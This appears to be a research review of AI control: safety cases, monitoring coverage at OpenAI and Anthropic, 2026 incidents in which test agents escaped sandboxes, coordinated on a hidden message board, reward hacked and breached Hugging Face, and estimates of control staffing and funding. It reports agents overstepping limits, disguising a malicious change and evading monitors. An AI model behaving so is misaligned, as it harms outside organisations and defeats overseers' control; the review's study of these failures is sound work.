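The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the most widely reviewed assessment of this kind of evidence, drew on over 100 experts and concluded that reliable safety testing before release had become harder. Models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), adds that some models can alter their behaviour when they notice the difference. The warning covers all kinds of safety tests, but it applies most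 strongly to the behavioural evidence behind "very low", which the sabotage tests are meant to protect.

### How a result enters a safety case

A clean evaluation doesn't show that an AI is safe to use until someone connects the test to the use. UK AISI sketched how a developer might do this for a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company, where the danger is that the agent leaks sensitive information. UK AISI says the argument depends on three claims:

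1. The red team got the AI to show its full ability to leak data.
2. The safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
3. The developer has been cautious in going from the test results to the probability of a leak in real use.

If the first claim is false, the measured rate is too low. If the red team succeeds in 1% of its attempts but a better one would have succeeded in 10%, the evaluation will miss that difference however cautious the test environment is. The third claim involves statistics, but a developer could not establish it by multiplying an average failure rate by the number of uses, because a scheming AI would look for the uses where the rate is highest.

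*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the sketch among the starting points for its literature search, as an example of how to link control requirements to claims, arguments and evidence.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 arranges its argument differently. Its first claim is about what to expect of the model, given experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them. The second is that Anthropic's assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals. Only the third, that the model could not have undermined this assessment, is about ability. If the model turned out to be scheming, UK AISI's sketch would still hold as long as its three claims were true, but Anthropic's second claim would be wrong and the company would have to fall back on its monitoring.

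### What the experiments add to role-plays and proofs

Yudkowsky's role-plays left five results and no transcripts. A control evaluation can produce hundreds of recorded attempts, and other researchers can repeat it with a different model or safeguard. It can also produce results unfavorable to the people who run it. For example, Anthropic published a much higher success rate for Mythos Preview than for its other models, and that result did not depend on how persuasive a person playing the AI was.

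A control evaluation tries to determine whether a particular AI, doing a particular job under particular safeguards, can cause a particular failure. The undecidability proofs left that question open. The evaluation's answer is a probability rather than the certainty of a proof.

Critics of boxing also never established how capable an AI must be before it can escape a box. Evaluators can now track how well containment holds from one model to the next by keeping the tasks and the monitor the same and measuring how often attacks succeed. This works only while the red team can attack as well as the AI could, and Vinge's prisoner would be far more capable than the red team.

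## What deployed systems and the 2026 breaches show

By 2026, AI companies were using control measures on agents that did real work for their staff and customers. That summer, agents from several of these companies broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Most of the evidence about the control measures and the breaches comes from the companies themselves.

### Monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic

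OpenAI monitors its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The company says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that before July it was already monitoring many of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It also reports monitoring a "significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents. Both claims are self-reported, and "significant majority" could mean 60% or 95%.

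METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. That is decent coverage against recurring problems, but an agent planning a single disastrous action could wait until nobody was monitoring it. The researchers also found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors.

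OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked this claim.

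David Rein's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March had also found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. METR then drew on a similar exercise in a wider assessment of whether AI companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. But the models of that time were too inept to make good use of the weaknesses, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Developers can't expect later models to be as inept.

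### Permission checks in Claude Code

Customers run AI agents too, usually without a security team to watch them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the questions by running the agent in a sandbox, which Anthropic calls safe but high-maintenance, or by switching the checks off, which it calls unsafe in most situations.

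Many users chose to do without the checks. Users reject only 3% of individual requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that in practice let the agent run any code it chose. The last two figures are stronger evidence than the 3%, because careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all requests were harmless.

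Anthropic's answer was a classifier that reviews each action before it runs and looks for destructive ones, such as mass file deletion. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* claims only that this is less risky than skipping all the checks. The company has since made auto mode the default on several of its plans.

Here an automated check replaced an inattentive human reviewer, largely because using a sandbox instead was too much trouble. Babcock and his co-authors had warned in 2016 that developers would get around inconvenient containment. However, a classifier that stops careless deletions isn't necessarily a control measure. It would also have to stop an agent that was trying to get a harmful action past it, and figures on how often people click "approve" don't show whether it would.

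### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into its systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face have given these dates:

- 12 May: during a training run, an OpenAI agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service.
- Late May: an OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
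- 4 July: heavy agent activity knocks out the internal service. The security team rebuilds it, which happens to erase the agents' message board, and the hacking tests resume.
- 8 July: agents set up a new message board and regain access to the internet.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 19 to 21 July: a security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it publicly admits its involvement.

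Semafor reports that about 1,200 agents shared the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and the credentials for its internal messaging platform. Hugging Face says in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that looked related to the hacking tests. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents also reached four other outside services. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

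OpenAI was slow to work out that its own agents were responsible. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Redwood counts catching an AI as a win because the developer can then stop using it. A low failure rate per attempt is therefore of little use to a company that doesn't recognise the attempts. OpenAI staff caught agents breaking the rules in late May, and the security team dealt with more agent activity in early July, but the company carried on both times. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

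OpenAI had also left its best safeguards off. The tests were meant to show what the models could do, so the company ran them with fewer restrictions than its products have, and its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover them. OpenAI now says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring, so detecting the same incident is weak evidence that the monitors would catch a different one. An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it, and the May observation did not.

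OpenAI's other retrospective test has a similar limit. In it, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The test measures propensity, and a scheming model might not respond to instructions in the same way.

### Breaches at other organisations

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). The breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In one breach, a malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

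A few days later, UK AISI's tests produced another case. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that agents built on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during its security evaluations. According to Cross's *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (2026), this happened on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in all. A rate of about 8% is high for actions nobody asked the agents to take, but these were hacking tests, and the rate in ordinary office work could be much lower.

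Cross also lists Meta among the companies whose agents escaped from a test and reached an outside organisation's systems. In November, there were reports that one of Meta's products, the Muse agent, had read an employee's private Signal messages, and that more than 24 posts on Meta's internal forums described things the agent had done unprompted. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* attributes these details to Reuters. A Meta spokesman called the cases isolated and blamed hallucinations for several.

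The same article mentions an unsanctioned attempt to hack a non-profit with Google's Gemini agents. If a person directed them, this was misuse and has little to do with control. The article also repeats a claim by NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, that two of xAI's agents tried 31 times in five days to open apps on its employees' accounts and failed each time. One owner had told the agent four times not to act on its own.

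### Misconfiguration, cheating and scheming

A correct configuration would probably have prevented Anthropic's breaches. A model can do damage without any hidden aims if testers tell it to break into a practice target while real ones are within its reach. The customers in Lampson's 1973 paper needed the same protection from an ordinary tax program.

OpenAI's containment was better than that, since the company had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. But the 2016 container paper had already required that tests running at the same time be unable to communicate, and in July agents from separate tests pooled their work for days. The paper also described a hypothetical AI that breaks out of a *Super Mario* game to get a higher score, without being hostile to anyone.

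The agents' motives seem to have been much like that. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for the answer elsewhere. This is called reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task in a way its designers did not intend.

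Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. Some had read about the test online and concluded that the scoring system would also check how they got the answer. They kept attacking Hugging Face to deal with that check, which OpenAI's version didn't have, and the days of hacking did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

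An agent pursuing only a higher score can still work against its safeguards. Several agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then continued. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The claim that the agents were scheming is stronger, and the evidence for it is thin. A schemer would hide its aims, but these agents wrote out their plans where OpenAI could later read them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to evade detection by people. In one such case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

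The incident therefore supports only part of control's central assumption. It shows that capable agents will sometimes work against a developer's safeguards without anyone telling them to. It doesn't show that they can conceal a plan for months, and monitors may be much worse at catching agents that don't write everything down. Anthropic's cases have less bearing on the assumption because their test environments were faulty. UK AISI's runs fall in between, because an unauthorised action could come from a careless agent or a determined one.

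Redwood's hope that people can guard many copies of an AI depends heavily on stopping the copies from coordinating, but the copies at OpenAI coordinated even though they had no tools for it. OpenAI believes this behaviour came from training other agents to work in teams. Shlegeris had expected copies of one AI to be either all scheming or all loyal, but some of these agents called the attack unethical and left. A second copy may therefore be a better reviewer than he feared when misbehaviour depends on circumstances and on pressure from other agents.

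The investigation itself gave evidence that untrusted monitoring can go wrong through leniency as well as collusion. The researchers had too much text to read, so they relied on OpenAI's models to analyse it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One AI analyst described the misleading code change without making clear that it was deceptive. A second, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The researchers saw no sign that either analyst was lying.

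### The pauses and the return to isolation

OpenAI deactivated the research model that had done most of the damage and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, and it restarted the run two days later, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

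OpenAI also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements were introduced, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours. No court has tested the claim. If it is true and the alert counted as severe, OpenAI exceeded its own limit by about an hour and a half. An AI thinking 16 times as fast as a person, as in Shlegeris's scenario, would do the equivalent of 32 hours of human thinking in two hours.

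OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. That month it also called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. UK AISI's sketch of a control safety case concerned an agent already in use. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to make the case earlier, when they know less about the model.

The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws they used. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (quoted in The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). That doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit,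 and nobody outside the company has confirmed the result.

OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Together with the more isolated sandboxes that the company announced in August, this is boxing in the ordinary sense. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which is closer to what control researchers recommend. Blocking internet access is easier during training than in a product, because no customer needs the agent to look things up.

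### Incidents that nobody reports

Counts of incidents vary widely. According to the California complaint, OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but told investigators about more than 80. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures probably cover different kinds of incident, from a serious breach to an agent opening a page it shouldn't have.

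None of them gives the rate at which safeguards fail. The true number of incidents depends on the share that a company detects. Eighty known incidents would mean 100 in total if the company detects 80% of them, and 1,600 if it detects 5%. A rising count could also mean that the company has started looking harder, as OpenAI did after July. A count of zero could come from a perfect box or from a monitor that never detects anything. Of the 2026 cases, only UK AISI's includes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

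A red team can estimate d, within statistical limits, by carrying out attacks and counting how many the monitors catch. METR warned in October that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so d may fall as models improve.

Outside investigators can't fill the gap if companies decide what they see. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the behaviour had begun in May and continued after the 13th. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. Readers on LessWrong complained that OpenAI could redact the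 report and refuse access next time. But the investigators said that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

People can also see rogue AI where there is none. In November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence had caused outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the aviation regulator. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

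The public record also over-represents attacks on outsiders, because a victim such as Hugging Face has its own logs and its own reasons to disclose an attack. If an AI secretly sabotages research inside the company that developed it, only that company could notice, and it may mistake the bad results for ordinary failed experiments.

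## How many people work on AI control

One person estimates that perhaps 40 to 100 people were working full-time on AI control in mid-2026, or about 5% to 7% of those doing technical AI safety research. The other published figures are also estimates. Nobody has published a census based on each organisation's own count of its control staff.

The estimates also differ in whom they include. A Redwood researcher who attacks AI monitors full-time clearly belongs in the count. An engineer who keeps such monitors running at an AI company may do as much to contain a misbehaving AI, but hardly any of the estimates would include them.

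### The published estimates

The long list of AI safety agendas that Gavin helped compile in 2023 is now an annual review. For the third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists about 70 groups that do technical safety research and estimates the number of full-time equivalent staff at each. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, a forum post from July 2026, instead estimates what share of the whole field works on control.

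| Date | Source | Method | What counts as control | Control FTEs | Other fields in the same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gavin's list | Guess from public documents and private correspondence | Redwood's control evaluations | 10 | Ambitious interpretability 80; capability evaluations about 63 |
| 2024 | Second edition of the review | Compilers' estimate | Control evaluations, mainly at Redwood | 9 | AI with formal safety proofs 10–50 |
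| September 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Team pages, LinkedIn and publications, then a guess | Organisations with "AI control" as their only category | 11 of 604 | Interpretability 122 |
| 2025 | Arb Research | About two hours per entry, public information only | Getting useful work from AIs assumed to be subverting safety measures | 5–50 | Chain-of-thought monitoring 10–100; safeguards over 100 |
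| July 2026 | *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* | One author's estimate | Control work at established groups | About 40 of 750 | Alignment about 180 |
| July 2026 | The same post | The same | As above, plus independent researchers, fellows and student groups | About 100 of 1,500 | Alignment about 300 |

In 2023, roughly an eighth as many people worked on control as on ambitious interpretability, the attempt to work out everything a neural network computes from the bottom up. Of the 63 people working on capability evaluations, 13 were at ARC Evals (now METR) and about 50 were elsewhere.

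The figures for 2023 (10) and 2024 (9) mostly describe one organisation, Redwood. The 2023 entry has Redwood's name in its title and a question mark after the 10. The 2024 entry names Redwood and four individuals. Both figures are guesses, so the difference between them is too small to be meaningful.

By the third edition, Arb Research listed UK AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Redwood. It estimated that 5 to 50 people worked on AI control, which could mean that the field had shrunk by almost half since 2024 or grown more than fivefold. The low end is hard to believe, since Redwood alone had about 10 people.

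A wide range at least reflects the unclear boundary of control research. The review lists chain-of-thought monitoring separately, with 10 to 100 FTEs, but a monitor that reads an AI's reasoning is a control measure if it would still work against an AI trying to fool it. Arb Research lists one paper on such monitoring under both control and chain-of-thought monitoring. Adding the ranges for the two fields gives 15 to 150 people, minus anyone counted in both.

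The safeguards entry is a worse fit. It covers classifiers and monitors that run alongside a model, and much of this work aims to stop outsiders from tricking a cooperative model into misbehaving. Some of the same software could also guard against a scheming model, but adding all 100 or more people to the control total would make the field look several times larger than it is.

### Correcting the September 2025 count

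Only two organisations in the September 2025 count have "AI control" as their category. They are Redwood Research, with 10 FTEs, and Luthien, with one. The author first gave a total of 620 active technical FTEs, so control's share was

11 / 620 ≈ 1.8%

The total counted Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. After a reader noticed, the author replaced the two entries with a single one of 30. The corrected total is 604. This is 16 less than the published total of 620, not 20 less, because the entries in the original table add up to 624. Control's share is still 1.8%.

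A much larger error comes from assigning all of an organisation's staff to one category. Anthropic's 40 FTEs all count as interpretability, and UK AISI's 50 all count as evaluations. Both organisations already had dedicated control teams in early 2025, according to *ControlConf 2026*, but the control total excludes them.

Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including one for control, and a Google DeepMind team that works on both control and alignment testing. A UK AISI job advert describes a control sub-team within its Red Team, which tests how well AI companies' control measures withstand attack. The advert lists a salary of £105,000 to £145,000 for the sub-team's leader but doesn't give the team's size. By July 2026, UK AISI was calling the group its Control Red Team.

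If Anthropic's 13 teams were all the same size, the control team would have about 3 of the 40 FTEs. A cautious assumption is therefore that 10% of the staff at Anthropic and UK AISI worked on control. A more generous assumption is 30%, which allows for a larger control team and for people elsewhere who worked on control part of the time.

| Assumption about Anthropic and UK AISI | Control FTEs | Share of 604 |
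|---|---|---|
| None of their staff work on control (the published categories) | 11 | 1.8% |
| 10% do | 11 + 4 + 5 = 20 | 3.3% |
| 30% do | 11 + 12 + 15 = 38 | 6.3% |

Even the cautious assumption nearly doubles the published figure. Applying the same percentages to Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs would raise the totals to 23 and 47, or 3.8% and 7.8%.

Counting each organization under a single category also inflates other fields. Interpretability has 122 FTEs in the count, including 40 at Anthropic, so anyone at Anthropic who worked on control is counted under interpretability instead. By this count, interpretability was 11 times the size of control. If 12 of Anthropic's 40 worked on control and UK AISI had another 15 control staff, interpretability had 110 people and control had 38, a ratio of about three to one.

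The count could also be too high, because it treats all 10 of Redwood's FTEs as control staff. Some may be managers or work on side projects, and Redwood has never worked on control alone. If only eight of the 10 worked on control, the share under the cautious assumption would fall from 3.3% to 3.0%.

### How reliable the entries are

For each organisation, the author looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Someone from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley replied that it had about 18 technical FTEs working on AI safety, not the 10 in the table. An error of eight people hardly affects the total of 604, but it matters a lot in a category with 11.

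The counts for the AI companies are the most doubtful. One reader was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, and another thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed in the table. The author agreed that he might be underestimating these companies because they had grown so fast. He had tried to include only teams working full-time on safety, which leaves out people who work on it occasionally.

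This matters for control because the uncounted control staff probably work at the companies. If Anthropic had 100 safety staff, the field would have 664 people, of whom 26 (3.9%) would work on control under the cautious assumption or 56 (8.4%) under the generous one. An even undercount across all organisations would not change control's share, but one concentrated in the companies probably makes that share look smaller than it is.

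University researchers are missing too, unless they belong to a group that the author recognised as a safety organisation. Readers also pointed to Chinese institutes that he had left out. The effect on control's share is harder to judge, but adding several hundred academics might well lower it, because most of the groups that Arb Research names under control are companies, Redwood or UK AISI.

The count also cannot show how control grew, because its author assumed, for simplicity, that every organisation had its 2025 staff and category from the day it was founded. Redwood started in 2021, so the data include 10 control researchers for that year, two years before the first control paper. Redwood's staff were working on the fan-fiction classifier at the time. The growth rate of 21% a year for the whole technical field has a similar weakness, because the data give Google DeepMind 30 safety staff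 in 2010, its founding year.

### The July 2026 estimate

The July 2026 post estimates that about 40 of 750 FTEs at established organisations work on control (5.3%), or about 100 of 1,500 when less established people are included (6.7%). The post gives control's share as roughly 5–6%, and the difference is well within the error of such round figures.

Both versions include safety staff at the leading AI companies, as the author confirmed in a reply to a commenter. They also sort people by what they work on, which avoids the main fault of the September 2025 count. The generous recalculation of that count gives 38 people and 6.3%, close to the narrow estimate made ten months later.

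The two sources aren't independent, though. The July 2026 post links to the earlier count, and 604 people growing at 21% a year would become about 708 after ten months, not far from the post's 750. The totals may agree because one author started from the other's figure. The estimate of 40 people on control can't have come from the published categories, which contain only 11, so it is at least partly a separate judgement.

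The broad version counts 750 more people than the narrow one, and 60 of them work on control. That is 8% of these newcomers, independent researchers and students, compared with 5.3% of the established staff. The difference could easily be due to rounding, since the estimates are rounded to the nearest 20 or 50. If it is real, control is more popular with people entering the field than with those already employed in it, which would be natural for an agenda that only got its name in 2023.

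The ratio of alignment to control researchers depends on definitions even more than the control figure does. The post gives 4.5 alignment researchers for each control researcher at established groups, and three to one in the broad count. Arb Research counts more than 500 FTEs working on what it calls iterative alignment, which means training models on feedback about their output. Most of these people work on the teams that turn a raw model into a product. Adding 500 of them to the 180 alignment researchers at established groups would raise the ratio to 17 to one. That ratio is fair only if teaching a chatbot to be polite and follow instructions counts as alignment research, which people in the field disagree about.

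Over a longer period, control appears to have grown faster than the rest of the field. Its estimated staff rose from about 10 people in 2023 to about 40 at established groups in 2026, while growth of 21% a year would have turned 10 into 16. Part of the increase comes from counting more organisations, since the 2023 figure covered only Redwood. But the control teams at UK AISI and the companies are mostly new, so much of the growth is probably real.

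### Papers on control

Publications are easier to count than staff because anyone can check a list of papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, read the titles and abstracts, and put each paper into the category that fitted best.

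| Topic | Papers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

They knew of only one paper from any organization that was explicitly presented as control research. It was Redwood's, and it could not appear in the table because Redwood isn't one of the three companies. Control had no name for most of the period, so a company paper on using a weaker model to check a stronger one would probably have been counted under human feedback, the largest category.

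The companies may have had people working on an area even if it has a zero in this table. Multi-agent safety, the study of risks from AIs interacting with each other, also has a zero, but Delaney and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind had published relevant research that their search rules missed. The table also leaves out unpublished research. They suggest that a company might be reluctant to publish on control because the techniques assume that its own models have unwanted intentions.

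They nevertheless expected the companies to do somewhat more control research if outsiders showed that it was promising, because they found nothing in the companies' incentives to prevent it. That forecast was right. Arb Research's 2025 list of control publications includes SHADE-Arena, which also appears among Anthropic's publications for the year, and by 2026 Anthropic was using SHADE-Arena to test new models.

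By number of outputs, control was a mid-sized area of AI safety research in 2025. Arb Research lists 22 outputs for control that year, compared with 17 for chain-of-thought monitoring and 6 for safeguards. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) website lists 34 papers on capability evaluations and 13 on autonomy evaluations, which test how well an AI completes long tasks by itself.

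But the number of papers is a poor guide to the number of people. Safeguards have the most staff of the three fields and by far the fewest outputs, probably because people who build classifiers for a product have less reason to write them up. The review lists only "some outputs", so it may be incomplete. Control's list is also somewhat padded, since at least seven of its 22 entries are about safety cases, some of them with little connection to control, and another is the announcement of a grant programme.

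The outputs allow a rough check on Arb Research's range of 5 to 50 staff. Two or three people did the research for Redwood's first control paper in about four months, or 8 to 12 person-months. If the 22 outputs took that long on average, they would represent 15 to 22 person-years, well within the range. A blog post takes much less time and a large set of test environments much more, so the check can only rule out the extremes. It would be surprising, for example, if five people had produced the whole list.

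### Conference attendance and safety teams

The control conference in April 2026 had 200 attendees, twice the broad estimate of how many people work on control (100) and five times the narrow one (40). They included company engineers and policy staff as well as researchers.

Two hundred people attending for two days spend 400 working days in total, slightly less than two years of one person's work. Attendance is better evidence of how many people might move into AI control if offered a job, and how many already use its results in other work, than of how many work on it now.

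Control researchers are only part of a company's safety team, so the size of that team sets an upper limit on their number. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of all staff at one of five large developers, less than 3% at two, less than 2% at another and less than 1% at the last. In a hypothetical company with 4,000 employees, a safety team at the 3% limit would have 120 people. If a tenth of them worked on control, that would be 12 people, which is 0.3% of the company and more people than Redwood had in 2025.

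These shares can also leave out people who work on control. The review lists many safety teams at OpenAI but no control team, although the company monitors most of its internal coding agents. The people who built and run that monitoring are either on a team with another name or outside the safety teams.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

After the breaches of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is more people than even the broad estimate of the whole control field, so counting them would more than double the total.

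Adding all 150 to the narrow estimate from July 2026 would clearly overcount the people working on control, giving 190 of 900 FTEs, or 21%. A company would need engineers to prevent its services from crashing and to protect customers' data from other customers even if its AIs were perfectly trustworthy.

Some of the security work can count as control, such as closing a gap in a sandbox or restricting which servers an agent can reach. If a tenth of the engineers did this kind of work, control would gain 15 people, and its share would rise from 5.3% to 7.2%.

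None of the published estimates would include even these 15. They count researchers, and Arb Research explicitly leaves out highly secure data centres and automated cybersecurity. That is reasonable for judging how much effort goes into new ideas about control, but it makes the estimates less useful for judging how well the world's AIs are contained, because many of the people who contain them aren't counted. The 2026 breaches involved misconfigured test environments and overlooked warnings, which engineers and security staff are better placed to fix than researchers.

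It seems best to count control researchers separately from staff who put control measures into practice. The best available estimate for researchers is 40 to 100 people, and nobody has estimated the number of staff in the second group. People who move between teams might also stay only a few months. If 150 engineers spend three months on the work and then return to their old jobs, they contribute 37.5 person-years, a quarter of what the headline number suggests.

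### When AI agents do the research

Arb Research labels its figures for safety teams "Not counting the AIs". The label is partly a joke, but headcount becomes less informative as AIs do more of the work.

Redwood Research lists three people as investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, but AI models did most of the reading. A count of full-time equivalents would include the few weeks those three people worked, but not the work the models did.

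Control research seems well suited to help from AI. The UK AISI advert is for someone to lead work on automated attacks against control measures, partly using language models as the attackers. An attack in a control evaluation either succeeds or fails, so an AI can try thousands of variations and learn from the results without a person judging each one. It is harder to tell an AI whether it has found a good theory of why models become misaligned.

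If a researcher spends 80% of the week on tasks that an AI can do ten times as fast, the same week's work takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 weeks with the AI, so the researcher gets through more than three and a half times as much. If AI helped every field equally, control's share of researchers would still be a fair guide to its share of the research. But if AI tripled the output of 40 control researchers and raised that of 180 alignment researchers by only half, the ratio of alignment research to control research would fall from 4.5 to 2.25, even though the number of people in each field stayed the same.

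Researchers also have unequal access to AI. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected AI to assist with much more safety research over time. They thought the companies were especially well placed because they could use their newest models before releasing them. UK AISI offers its staff early access to several companies' models and plenty of computing power. An independent researcher with a monthly subscription has neither, but counts the same as an Anthropic employee in the broad estimate.

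AI agents can't simply be counted as extra staff either. An AI that might be scheming is a poor choice to design its own monitor, and people have to check its work on control more carefully than its work on almost anything else. In the Hugging Face investigation, for instance, the AI analysts were too lenient about a deceptive code change. The time people have for these checks limits how much of the AIs' work they can rely on, so a small number of control researchers may remain a bottleneck however many agents they have.

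## How much money AI control has received

Funding is better documented than staff time, because American charities file tax returns and several funders publish their grants, but few of these records mention AI control. The largest grants to the organisation that founded the agenda were general support, which the recipient can spend as it chooses. AI companies don't appear to publish their own spending on control.

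### Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood Research

Redwood's main known funder is Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Its published grants to Redwood total $26.5 million.

| Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.42 million, in four grants | General support |
| 2022 | $10.7 million over 18 months | General support |
| 2023 | $5.3 million | General support |
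| 2025 | $1.1 million | Work with outside researchers on technical AI safety |

Open Philanthropy did not mention AI control in its descriptions of Redwood for these grants. In 2021, it called Redwood a new institution for research on AI alignment. In 2022 and 2023, it described Redwood as "focused on aligning advanced AI with human interests".

Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2022 grants to Redwood came to $20.1 million, or 76% of the total, but they should not count as funding for control. Redwood was then working on its fan-fiction classifier and on interpretability. Shlegeris and Greenblatt didn't take up control until 2023, so Open Philanthropy can't have meant the earlier grants to pay for it.

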